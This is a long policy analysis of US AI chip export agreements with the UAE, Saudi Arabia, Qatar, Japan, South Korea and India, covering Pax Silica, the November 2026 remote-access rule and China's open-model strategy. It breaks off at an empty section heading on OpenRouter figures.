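On 15 May 2025, Trump and the Emirati president unveiled a much larger project in Abu Dhabi, a data-centre campus with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts, about the output of five large nuclear reactors. Under the plan in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), G42 will build the campus and American companies will help run it. Only large American cloud companies and other approved cloud providers may use the computing power, and the two governments promised to work together to strengthen checks on customers.

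The first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, should cost about $30 billion. G42 pays for the buildings, according to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center*. OpenAI and Oracle operate the cluster and Nvidia supplies GB300 systems, according to *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025), an official Emirati page on mohamedbinzayed.ae. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* says that the Emirates, as the first partner in OpenAI for Countries, also promised to invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, says the Emirates also agreed to cut its AI ties with China.

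OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, said that OpenAI would provide the engine and partner countries the steering. Schwartz (2025), in *OpenAI wants to help countries develop their own AI capabilities*, also quotes G42's technology chief, Kiril Evtimov, who made a more modest claim: "Technically, this is probably as sovereign as it will get." Evtimov's description is closer to the published terms. The Emirates can choose how its ministries use the models, but OpenAI and Oracle run the machines, and the US government decides who may buy the chips.

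What Washington received is hard to value. The Emirates has promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, according to the U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council's *New Deputy Assistant Secretary of Commerce Highlights Continued Momentum*. That averages $140 billion a year, about a quarter of Emirati GDP. Some of the money would probably have gone to the United States anyway, and some may never arrive. The promise to match spending on Emirati data centres with spending on American ones is more specific. A dollar-for-dollar match for Stargate UAE alone would require $30 billion, but the Commerce Department did not define "matching" when it announced in July 2026 that the Emirates had reaffirmed the commitment.

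### From quotas to licence-free chips

On 19 November 2025 (Middle East Institute, *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia*, 2026), Washington approved direct chip sales to two Gulf companies, G42 and Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, Humain. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made the approval conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not describe them.

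Humain said that its projects would use about 600,000 Nvidia chips, and it had signed up Elon Musk's xAI as the first customer for a site of roughly 500 megawatts, according to Particle.news' *U.S. Clears Nvidia AI Chip Exports to Saudi Humain and UAE’s G42*. The approval covered about 6% of the chips Humain planned to use. A small first quota helps a government keep leverage, because the buyer soon has to come back for more.

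The Emirates escaped this arrangement, at least for a time. On 10 July 2026 the Commerce Department moved the country into a group of close allies for export control purposes, which does not include Saudi Arabia. One reason, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), was the Emirates' support for Operation Epic Fury, the American part of the US-Israeli war on Iran that began in February. Gulf Times' *US makes it easier to export certain military items, AI chips* (2026) reported that the Emirates is the only member of the group that does not belong to the multilateral export control regimes.

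The upgrade did not open the whole country to chip sales. Under the rule, published in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), an exporter still needs a licence unless the recipient and all the users are on an approved list:

- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or contractors.
- G42 and its subsidiary Core42, whose approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless the Bureau acts. To keep it, they must become American companies by then or apply again.
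- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries. Anthropic is not on the list.

G42 plans to become an American company, owned mainly by American investors, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war*. That would put it more firmly under American law. But majority American ownership would not by itself show who controlled the company, because a minority shareholder can keep most of the votes.

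### Qatar's 300,000 chips

The Qatari agreement of 23 November 2026 went back to quotas. The Commerce Department agreed to authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028. QAI, the state's AI company, can receive up to 100,000, and the other 200,000 are for data centres in Qatar run by American companies.

QAI's allowance matches the doubled national cap in Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, but the Qatari announcement states the allowance in chips rather than computing power. If the full agreement does the same, QAI could get far more computing power by waiting for newer chips.

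The Commerce Department presented the deal as a follow-up to an economic partnership worth "at least $1.2 trillion" that was announced during Trump's visit in May 2025. That figure is more than five times Qatar's annual economic output, so it is a poor guide to what Qatar gave for the chips. The department's announcement does not specify any investment that Qatar must make before the chips arrive.

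| Agreement | What Washington received | What American companies received | What the host received | Who operates the chips | Public security conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and G42, April 2024 | G42's commitment to American security and export standards | A stake in G42 and its cloud business for Microsoft | $1.5 billion and more data centres | Microsoft, in its own data centres | A list of subjects, including export controls and checks on customers |
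| Abu Dhabi campus and Stargate UAE, May 2025 | Promises of matching investment and fewer AI ties with China | Sites for OpenAI and Oracle; sales for Nvidia | A national AI campus | OpenAI and Oracle at Stargate UAE | Approved cloud providers only; checks on customers; measures against diversion |
| Chips for G42 and Humain, November 2025 | Security and reporting commitments | Chip sales | Up to 35,000 GB300s, or the equivalent, for each company | Not stated | Official monitoring, with no details of the requirements |
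| Emirati upgrade, July 2026 | A renewed investment promise, after military help | Licence-free supply for eight companies | Licence-free chips for the government and, until April 2027, G42 | Depends on the buyer | Approved recipients only; rules on prohibited uses still apply |
| Qatar, November 2026 | A further step in a $1.2 trillion partnership | Up to 200,000 chips for data centres they run | Up to 100,000 chips for QAI | American companies for two-thirds; not stated for QAI's share | Limits on physical and remote access; checks on customers; official monitoring |

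Less is public about the security terms than about the rest of the agreements. The Commerce Department names the kinds of rules Qatar accepted, but outsiders cannot tell how many customers a data centre must check, what happens after a breach or whether American inspectors may enter without notice.

### What stood in December 2026

Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reported that G42's subsidiary Khazna had finished two buildings for the first 200 megawatts of the Abu Dhabi campus and was starting to test their power, cooling and equipment before normal use. The partners had promised to have this capacity, 4% of the planned 5 gigawatts, running in 2026, so they had only weeks left. *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reported that Khazna was also about to deliver a 100-megawatt data centre in the emirate of Ajman.

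Microsoft's data centres are further along, since it already had chips equivalent to 21,500 A100s in the country by late 2025. In Saudi Arabia, Humain was trying to raise an initial $2.5 billion in September 2026 and said its plan for more than 6 gigawatts was on schedule, according to the Saudi newspaper الاقتصادية's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). The Qatari deal was barely two weeks old. The official announcements give the number of chips each buyer is allowed to have, not the number delivered.

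### How much power 300,000 chips need

A rough estimate of Qatar's electricity needs also helps to compare the other projects, some of which count chips and some megawatts.

1. Nvidia sells the GB300 in racks of 72 chips. A rack draws about 140 kilowatts, including its other processors and internal network, or roughly 2 kilowatts per chip.
2. At that rate, 300,000 chips need 600 megawatts.
3. Cooling and electrical losses might add 30% in a hot climate, for a total of 780 megawatts.

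Running at full load all year, the chips would use 6.8 terawatt-hours, more than a tenth of Qatar's electricity. The figure could be higher because the deal runs through 2028 and newer chips draw more power. If half the chips needed 3 kilowatts each, the total would be about 975 megawatts. Qatar has plenty of gas, but it would have to build power stations and grid connections in time.

By the same measure, the first 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi could hold about 100,000 chips. G42's quota of 35,000 would have filled roughly a third of that capacity. OpenAI and Oracle needed permission for their own chips, so under the original licences, Washington had several chances to slow the project.

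### What happens if the licences stop

Supporters of these deals argue that a country that depends on American chips will be more reluctant to defy the US government. Installed chips keep working after a ban, so the strength of that argument depends on how quickly they lose their value.

Suppose a host has 1% of the world's AI computing power when its licences stop, and world capacity grows 2.5-fold a year. The host's own capacity stays the same, so its share falls to 0.4% after one year and 0.16% after two, halving about every nine months.

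| Growth in world capacity | Share left after one year | Share left after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold a year | 40% of the starting share | 16% |
| 1.5-fold a year | 67% | 44% |

A country that wants to be a world centre for AI always needs the next shipment of chips more than the last one. To hold its share for one year at the faster rate, it has to add one and a half times the computing power it already owns. If Qatar had installed all 300,000 of its chips, it would need computing power equal to another 450,000 the following year.

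But existing systems keep working as the share falls. Two years after a ban, a Qatari hospital could still run the same model on the same chips. The threat of a ban therefore gives much more leverage over a government that wants to sell computing power to other countries or train frontier models than over one that mainly wants to automate its own ministries. Saudi Arabia and the Emirates both have the larger ambition, so the threat should matter to them.

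Washington's leverage also depends on whether it would carry out a suspension. A suspension would cost Nvidia its sales in the host country, strand the American companies that operate data centres there and endanger the investment promised in return. The host could hope that a year of lobbying would end the ban, since lobbying ended the ban on Nvidia's H20 chip in less time. The July 2026 rule also removed many small opportunities to bargain. The Bureau expects it to eliminate about 50 licence applications a year, each of which officials could have delayed or approved with conditions.

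The Bureau can tighten the rules again quickly, because the law exempts such changes from public notice and comment. The expiry date on G42's approval is even more useful, because officials can let the approval lapse without accusing an ally of anything or announcing a punishment.

### Chips that Washington cannot recall

Once a chip is in Abu Dhabi, no American official can order it back. A host that expected a break with Washington could also buy as many chips as possible beforehand. This objection is strongest for chips the host runs itself, such as QAI's and those of the Emirati armed forces, which can now buy without a licence.

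Having American operators reduces the problem, because Washington can order OpenAI and Oracle to stop serving a customer at Stargate UAE. The Qatari deal puts two-thirds of the chips in American-run data centres, which is probably the best protection in its published terms.

Location still matters because the more computing power American companies keep in the Gulf, the more they lose if relations break down. At 5 gigawatts, the Abu Dhabi campus could hold about 2.5 million chips, and the companies using them would push hard for good relations with the Emirates. Oil companies did much the same in 1973, when they lobbied Washington on Saudi Arabia's behalf.

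### Ties with China

G42's break with its Chinese suppliers is the best evidence that control over chip exports gives the United States effective leverage. G42 announced the break before Microsoft invested and before G42 had permission to buy large numbers of American chips. Similar American pressure over Huawei had failed two years earlier, in the F-35 talks. The pressure may have worked this time because nobody was selling a good alternative to Nvidia's best chips in large quantities, whereas France had offered one to the F-35. If so, the leverage will weaken as Chinese chips improve.

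The Gulf states also did not promise to break with China entirely. The Emirates agreed to cut ties in AI but not in trade, ports or telephone networks, and Saudi Arabia still uses Huawei's cloud services. The Jerusalem Post reported that Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told the Wall Street Journal that Emirati help in the war with Iran did not prove that the Emirates were able "to keep a data center secure".

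Washington has kept some control over who uses the chips. Under the July rule, buyers on the approved list are still subject to controls on how they use chips. Morrison Foerster counts the remote-access rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security issued in November among these controls, so even G42 would probably need a licence for chips if its data centre supplied significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Bureau also keeps an export control officer in the Emirates. One officer can investigate suspicious shipments, but could hardly monitor who logs in to hundreds of thousands of chips. The operators have to do that monitoring, although they earn money from every customer they accept.

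### Data centres as military targets

The war with Iran showed that a hostile neighbour could interrupt AI in the Gulf faster than Washington could. After the United States and Israel began striking Iran in February 2026, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. Attacks in March damaged two Amazon Web Services data centres in the Emirates and one in Bahrain. The Straits Times reported that Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted six months later.

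Stargate UAE is an obvious target for an enemy of both the United States and the UAE, because their presidents unveiled the data centre as a symbol of their partnership. In April the Iranian armed forces released a video naming it as a potential target, with a map of its supposed location. Two people familiar with the project confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran attacked during the war.

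The Emirates has been changing its plans for the later phases, which Reuters' sources said would probably become a network of sites across the country instead of one large campus. Officials were considering underground halls, air defences and, for the most sensitive data, facilities inside mountains. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned and that it continuously reviews the details. The two accounts can both be true, since the sources expected the first phase to continue with some extra protection, and Khazna has since finished its buildings.

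Spreading out the sites limits what one missile can destroy, but it requires more power lines, backup equipment and guards. It also makes inspection harder, because officials have to check chips in more places. Reuters could not establish how much the changes would cost or delay the project. Investors had not abandoned the main projects by December, which suggests they still consider the region worth the risk.

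The attacks give both sides leverage. A host that loses chips to a missile needs Washington's permission to replace them and American help to defend the rest, but the United States also needed the host during the war. The Wall Street Journal reported that Emirati officials approached the White House about chips soon after the fighting began and pointed to India, which had gained better trade treatment after becoming a major defence partner. The Emirates had held similar status since 2024, and the Emirati ambassador, Al Otaiba (2026), said in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba* that only one other nation shared it. The Emirates received the better trade treatment in July, having used its military help to obtain chips that Washington could offer because it controlled access to them.

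### Emirati business with the Trump family

Sheikh Tahnoon also chairs MGX, an Emirati investment company that owns shares in American AI companies. The Trump family has a large stake in World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company that issues a digital dollar. In May 2025, two weeks before the presidents unveiled the campus, World Liberty announced that MGX would use this digital dollar to invest $2 billion in the exchange Binance. The issuer of a digital dollar holds real money in reserve and keeps the interest. At 4% interest, $2 billion in reserves would earn $80 million a year for as long as the coins stayed in use.

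The July 2026 rule names MGX. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that it intends to "favorably review" licence applications involving the company, and gave no separate reason for singling it out. Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a Democratic member of Congress, said the new chip access "smells like it could be an illegal pay-to-play scheme". The White House denied any conflict of interest.

The administration has a good answer to the charge that business explains the whole policy. The Biden administration had already licensed chips for Microsoft's data centres in the UAE and made the country a Major Defense Partner, and the UAE had given the United States real help against Iran. Saudi Arabia and Qatar also received chips. But none of this explains the sentence about MGX. A record of who asked for that sentence and whether the reviewing departments agreed would help settle the matter.

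A conflict of interest could weaken American leverage even if nobody broke the law. If inspectors found Chinese customers using an Emirati data centre, the obvious response would be to let G42's approval lapse. That would anger Tahnoon, whose investment company also does business with the president's family. Officials might act anyway, but the threat works only if the Emiratis believe it in advance, and Tahnoon has more reason than most foreign buyers to expect the president to overrule those officials.

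## What the Asian agreements gave each side

The Gulf states offered money, land and electricity for American chips. Japan and South Korea can also bargain with supplies that American chip designers need. The Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. Japanese companies make most of the photoresist, a light-sensitive coating that factories use to print circuits on silicon, and many of the machines that apply it. If Washington stopped Nvidia's sales to South Korea, Seoul could in theory hold back the memory for Nvidia's next chips.

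Washington has leverage over the Koreans too. Samsung and SK Hynix make memory chips in China with American equipment, and in 2025 the Commerce Department withdrew the standing permission that let them bring in more of that equipment. It then gave them permission for 2026 only, so they will need new approval for later years. India has much less hardware to bargain with, but it has 1.4 billion potential customers and about a fifth of the world's chip designers.

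### The deals with Japan and South Korea

Trump visited Japan and South Korea in late October 2025, and his officials signed a "Technology Prosperity Deal" with each government. The deals cover AI, quantum computing and several other fields. The governments agreed to promote exports of the whole AI stack, work together on technical standards and protect sensitive research. The deals are memoranda without legal force, and they do not guarantee anyone a particular number of chips. In December 2025 the United States suspended a similar deal with Britain because it was unhappy with the wider trade talks, so the Japanese and South Korean deals could be suspended too.

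Japan and South Korea made firmer investment promises. Japan promised to invest $550 billion in the United States by January 2029, and South Korea $350 billion. In return, Washington set its tariffs on most of their goods at 15%. The American president chooses the projects and can raise tariffs on a country that does not pay. Trump threatened to raise tariffs on South Korea in January 2026, when its parliament had not yet approved the arrangement. The money is for many industries, but some should help AI. The largest of the first Japanese projects is a gas power plant in Ohio, which could supply data centres.

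### Nvidia and OpenAI in South Korea

On 31 October 2025 Nvidia announced plans to supply South Korea with more than 260,000 of its advanced chips. The government would get up to 50,000, for Korean cloud companies and a national computing centre. Samsung, SK and Hyundai would use about 50,000 each, and the internet company Naver would take 60,000. Nvidia did not publish a price, but at $30,000 to $40,000 a chip, the total would be worth roughly $8–10 billion.

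That is nearly as many chips as Qatar may receive through 2028 under its agreement with the United States. South Korea is a close ally whose companies did not need a licence, so Nvidia could make the commitment itself.

OpenAI went to South Korea mainly to buy memory chips. On 1 October 2025 it signed letters of intent with Samsung and SK, under which the two groups would aim to supply its Stargate data centres with memory from up to 900,000 silicon wafers a month. Estimates at the time put this at about 40% of world output of DRAM, the type of memory used to make high-bandwidth memory. Samsung and SK would also explore building data centres in South Korea with OpenAI.

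The letters of intent gave Samsung and SK a reason to expand their factories, and may have given OpenAI an early claim on memory that became scarce and expensive within months. They did not oblige OpenAI to buy anything, and the 900,000 figure was a maximum.

### Three questions about Nvidia's Korean chips

By the test set out earlier, Nvidia acted in South Korea as an ordinary exporter, not an instrument of American foreign policy.

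The US government did not choose the buyers, though it could have blocked sales to them by requiring a licence. Two days after the announcement, Trump said in a television interview that only the United States would have the most advanced chips. This worried some Koreans, but he did not then ban sales to South Korea.

The published terms do not include any American aims either. Nvidia announced no requirement that Korean buyers avoid Chinese suppliers or invest in the United States. The full contracts could contain such terms, but the American government had no licence it could use to require them.

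Nvidia would almost certainly have made the same deal without the American government's involvement, because South Korea wanted the chips, could pay for them and makes the memory Nvidia depends on. The deal served the South Korean government's aims more clearly than the American government's, since Seoul was buying some of the chips itself and wanted to make the country a leading AI power.

### American companies in India

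The biggest commitments in India also come from companies. In October 2025 Google announced a $15 billion AI centre in Visakhapatnam. Microsoft promised $17.5 billion that December, and Amazon promised $35 billion, though that figure covers all its Indian businesses. In February 2026 OpenAI agreed to use data centres built by the Tata group, starting with 100 megawatts and possibly growing to a gigawatt.

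The two governments have mostly made it easier for these companies to invest. India offered foreign cloud companies a tax holiday until 2047 on services they sell to customers outside India from Indian data centres. In a joint statement with the United States in February 2026, India said it intended to buy $500 billion of American goods over five years, and the two governments planned to increase trade in AI chips and other data-centre equipment. India's intention to buy is not a contract, and the statement did not set a target for chips.

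India's largest gain from Washington was probably the end of the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have capped its purchases of AI chips. India can now buy them without a cap or a general licence requirement. But American companies will run much of the new capacity, so the investments do little to ease the fear of a cut-off that Modi expressed in June 2026.

| Commitment | How firm it was | When it falls due | First steps |
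|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's $550 billion | Not legally binding, but tariffs can enforce it | January 2029 | Three projects worth about $36 billion, named in February 2026 |
| South Korea's $350 billion | The same | No more than $20 billion a year in cash; $150 billion is for shipbuilding | A dispute over parliamentary approval in January 2026 |
| Nvidia's 260,000 chips | A company announcement | Over several years | About 13,000 chips for the government, from a purchase it had arranged before the announcement |
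| OpenAI with Samsung and SK | Letters of intent | No public deadline | An agreement in December 2025 for a Samsung company to resell ChatGPT to businesses |
| Google, Microsoft and Amazon in India | The companies' own investment plans | 2029 or 2030 | Microsoft planned to open a large group of data centres in Hyderabad in mid-2026 |

Most of these promises run well beyond 2026, so slow progress does not yet mean anyone has broken them. But a company can cut its plans if demand falls, as OpenAI did in Britain, and neither government could easily stop it.

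### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is an attempt to join such partners into one supply chain. Its architect is Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs. The United States, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Israel and Britain signed its founding declaration on 12 December 2025. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined next, according to the Hudson Institute (2026), and India signed in February 2026.

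The group grew quickly after that. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) reported that nine new parties joined at a summit in June. By late 2026 its members were 26 countries and the European Union. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, was only an observer.

Members agree to cooperate on minerals, energy, chips, manufacturing and data centres, to depend less on vulnerable suppliers, and to encourage investment in one another's industries. The declaration is a statement of shared aims, with no spending targets or chip quotas. Members do not have to endorse Washington's views on AI regulation, which are in a separate document. Nearly three dozen countries promised in that document to put growth ahead of strict rules, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration*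 (2026).

Opinions differ about what membership in Pax Silica is worth. According to the Carnegie Endowment's account of India's decision to join, some commentators see it as a club whose members could enforce chokepoints in the chip supply chain. Japan and the Netherlands could be powerful members because their companies make machines that chip factories cannot easily replace. India has no comparable chokepoint, but membership may help it attract factories.

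In November 2026 ten members, including Japan, South Korea, India and Singapore, signed a further agreement, the San Francisco Declaration, to prevent the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive technology. It sets up five working groups but does not impose immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). Its members have so far mainly agreed to continue discussions, which could eventually lead to common export controls.

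In August 2026 the State Department also said it wanted to spend up to $50 million on a digital system that would speed chips, minerals and AI equipment through customs by recording where they came from. The pilot is in Panama, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026), and other members would follow if it works.

Good shipping records could help officials notice when a crate of chips goes missing between Taiwan and Malaysia. They would not help with remote access, because a company in Shanghai can use chips in Malaysia without moving them.

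### How the remote-access rule works

Until November 2026, renting out such chips was largely legal. The Bureau of Industry and Security advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network did not count as an export. As the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a data centre could therefore let a Chinese company use chips that would have needed a licence to be shipped to China.

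The new rule took effect on 19 November. It still does not treat remote access itself as an export. Instead, it controls the supply of chips to data centres that offer the access. Suppose a seller has an order from a data centre company for 2,000 advanced Nvidia chips. It now has to work through these questions:

1. Is the buyer Chinese? If the buyer or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters in China, the sale needs a licence wherever the chips are going. This requirement dates from 2023, and the Bureau restated it in May 2026, according to Quartz (2026).
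2. Is the data centre in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil? If so, the sale needs a licence unless the buyer is American or has an American parent. The exemption requires monthly reports, according to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*.
3. Will the data centre supply significant computing power to Chinese companies? If the seller knows that it will, the sale needs a licence even if the data centre is in Japan or belongs to Microsoft.
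4. Could the answer change later? An operator that takes on a large Chinese customer after the chips arrive needs its own licence. Centres that already had such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one.

In American export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is very likely. A seller therefore cannot protect itself by declining to ask who the customers are.

The limit for significant computing power is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which the Bureau calculates by multiplying a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it processes. About 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips reach the limit, as do far fewer of its newest ones. The limit is less than half of what the AI Diffusion Rule would have let a company order in a year without a licence. That much computing power is too little to train a frontier model in a reasonable time, but enough to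 run one for many users.

Officials will consider these licences case by case, so Chinese customers do not face an automatic ban. Foreign products with only a small share of American parts are often exempt from export controls, but Morrison Foerster points out that under this rule the exemption does not apply to chips intended for such data centres.

Another part of the rule affects Asian chip designers. A factory that makes an advanced chip must presume it is a restricted AI chip unless it has grounds to conclude otherwise. The rule gives designers in countries where AI chips need a licence fewer ways to overcome this presumption, so a start-up in Singapore could find it harder to have even a non-AI chip made in Taiwan.

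Data centres may also face questions about earlier remote access. Morrison Foerster calls some of the Bureau's claims about the legal status of that access "contestable". If officials now treat some of those arrangements as violations, companies that relied on the 2009 advice will have good reason to object.

### Why Singapore and Malaysia matter

Many technology companies have their regional headquarters in Singapore, and large companies often handle invoices there but send the goods elsewhere. Sales figures can therefore give a misleading picture of Singapore's importance. In Nvidia's financial year to January 2025, customers billed in Singapore accounted for 18% of its revenue, but products shipped there accounted for less than 2%. Billing in one country and shipping to another is legal, but it makes it harder for officials to work out where a chip ends up.

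AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) put investment in Malaysia's data centres at nearly $100 billion since 2021. *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) reported that the country has 117 data centres, which could draw up to 23,500 megawatts, almost five times the planned capacity of the Abu Dhabi campus. Actual use is probably much lower, since operators reserve electricity years ahead.

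Chinese companies turned to South-East Asia to rent chips they could not import. The New York Times reported that a company called Speedmatrix had operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore (Tan, 2026, *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*). On 24 November the United States put Speedmatrix, Megaspeed and five related companies on its trade blacklist, citing a significant risk of diversion.

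### How the partners reacted

Two days after the rule came out, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data centres to comply. He also asked Washington to clarify how the licences would work and what services the centres could still offer third parties, according to The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026). After the blacklisting, his ministry arranged for data centre operators to be told not to host or serve the seven companies, so Malaysian officials were helping to carry out an American decision.

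On 1 December the prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, told parliament that Malaysia would accept American conditions on American companies, but would not stop Chinese or other companies from investing and making chips for their own markets. Under the condition he described, American companies could export chips they made in Malaysia only to the United States, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). The November rule instead concerns chips going into Malaysia and who uses them there. Anwar could welcome a Chinese chip factory without breaking that rule, but a data centre for Chinese AI developers would be much harder to accommodate.

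He has reasons to avoid choosing a side. In the first nine months of 2026, Malaysia approved about 60 billion ringgit of American investment and 38 billion of Chinese investment across all industries. Data centres and cloud computing made up more than a third of all the investment it approved.

Investors reacted faster than the government. Teoh (2026) reported in *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* that, according to banking executives, about half of the financing deals for new Malaysian data centres had stalled. This was on 13 November, before the rule came out, so the smuggling investigations and the expectation of new controls had already frightened lenders. A former project manager with no stated stake in the outcome told Mustaffa that up to half of the signed future capacity in South-East Asia might never be built, but this is one person's guess.

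Singapore said less; its government was reviewing the rule, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026). Singapore is the only one of the five countries in the rule that belongs to Pax Silica.

### Promoting sales and restricting them in the same week

The text of the Bureau's rule became public on 16 November and listed Singapore as a higher-than-normal diversion risk. The same day, the Commerce Department designated the first 33 export packages, and *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) reported that Singapore had joined nine other governments in promising to protect sensitive technology. A bank in Jakarta could now choose one of the designated American packages and then find that its preferred Indonesian data centre needed a licence for the chips.

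The two policies make more sense together if Washington wants American companies to run the data centres as well as supply them. Google can still bring chips to Malaysia without the country-based licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for it. This gives officials better information about who uses the chips. It also gives American cloud companies an advantage that depends little on how well they check their customers, and makes it harder for Malaysia to build its own data centre industry.

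Singapore's treatment weakens the case for joining Pax Silica. Singapore was a founding member but got no exemption. Japan and South Korea avoided the list, probably because officials saw less risk of diversion there, not because they had signed. Washington could repair some of the damage by using the new working groups to agree on what Singapore must do to leave the list, such as sharing customs records and inspecting data centres jointly.

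Much also depends on how fast the Bureau works. If it approves an ordinary Malaysian data centre within its 90-day limit, the licence will be an irritation. If the centre waits six months, as many American technology companies say they have, its bank may withdraw the loan before the chips arrive.

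## Whether restriction sends buyers to Chinese AI

A Malaysian data centre that can't get Nvidia chips in time might buy Huawei's, and a ministry that fears losing access to an American model might download a Chinese one. Promoters of American exports and critics of American controls both expect this to happen often. Whether they are right depends on what China offers abroad and whether American restrictions are the reason buyers choose Chinese products.

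### What China offers abroad

China's best-known AI offering is models that anyone can download. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai and Moonshot AI all publish the weights of their leading models, and official plans encourage this practice. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) traces this support through China's 14th Five-Year Plan, which promoted open-source communities, to a 2025 plan for global AI governance. The 2025 plan also calls for helping developing countries build AI skills, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026).

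In July 2026 Xi Jinping opened China's main AI conference in Shanghai for the first time. At the conference, China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization and promised to provide AI as an "international public good". *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world* (Lim and Wen, 2026) reports that many analysts see the new body as a rival to Pax Silica.

Huawei markets cloud services that include DeepSeek to African customers, according to The Decoder, and DeepSeek is often the default chatbot on Huawei's phones. Huawei's AI chips are in short supply in China, and the company has found it harder to export them. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a project with 3,000 of the chips, then withdrew the remarks a day later.

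*U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets*, a study by Wang and Siler-Evans (2026) for the think tank RAND, describes Chinese developers as relying extensively on subsidies from government and state-owned companies for training, data, computing and electricity. A survey by the bank UBS, reported in Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter*, found that the developers mostly earn gross margins of 20% to 40%. They could earn these margins and still rely on subsidies, because gross margins normally leave out the cost of training a model.

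Less is publicly known about how Beijing controls the companies. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) mentions "golden shares" (small state holdings with special rights) in leading AI firms. For example, a state-backed investor took 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary in 2021 and appointed a director. Such a director could influence foreign sales, but that is an inference, since the best-known golden shares are about controlling news and video.

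The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese officials had told leading AI researchers and executives to avoid travelling to the United States. In January 2026 China's commerce ministry said it would review Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company that Chinese founders had moved to Singapore. These steps suggest that Beijing wants to keep skilled people and technology from leaving, but they do nothing to win foreign customers.

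### Whether DeepSeek acts for the state

DeepSeek's open releases do not look like acts of foreign policy under the three-question test used for American companies. Beijing cannot choose the customers, because anyone can download the weights, and the licence places almost no conditions on their use. DeepSeek also had a good commercial reason to publish its models, since many foreign companies would not send their data to a server in China but might run a Chinese model on their own servers.

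Other Chinese developers had similar reasons. The Journal attributes their expansion abroad largely to intense competition at home. Lim and Wen write that Chinese openness suits Xi's message, though "not necessarily by geopolitical design". Stanford HAI considers government support a substantial cause of the open models' success, but not the only one, and warns that it may not last. DeepSeek therefore seems to act mainly in its own interest, in a way that its government approves of and helps to fund.

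Beijing also has little to threaten foreigners with when they download a model's weights. It would have more power over a country that used DeepSeek's own servers or built its data centres with Huawei's chips.

### Beijing's refusal of the H200

Beijing gave its companies much firmer direction on chips. After Washington approved limited sales of Nvidia's H200, Beijing discouraged Chinese AI developers from buying it, even though it was better than the domestic chips they could get. Graylin and Rosenwasser say the aim was to push demand towards Chinese chip makers. Without that pressure, the developers would probably have bought the H200.

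Graylin and Rosenwasser see this as a sign that China is not in an all-out race to build human-level AI. It may instead show that Beijing would accept somewhat weaker models for a few years to end its reliance on Nvidia.

Jensen Huang argued that selling to China would keep Chinese developers on American chips, but when Washington allowed the sale, Beijing steered them away anyway, which weakens his argument. But Bloomfield and Gordon cite Federal Reserve researchers who found that Chinese firms cut off by chip controls did turn to suppliers outside the United States, including Chinese ones. Lifting the controls may not bring those customers back, because Beijing learned from earlier bans not to count on American supply.

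### What the OpenRouter figures measure

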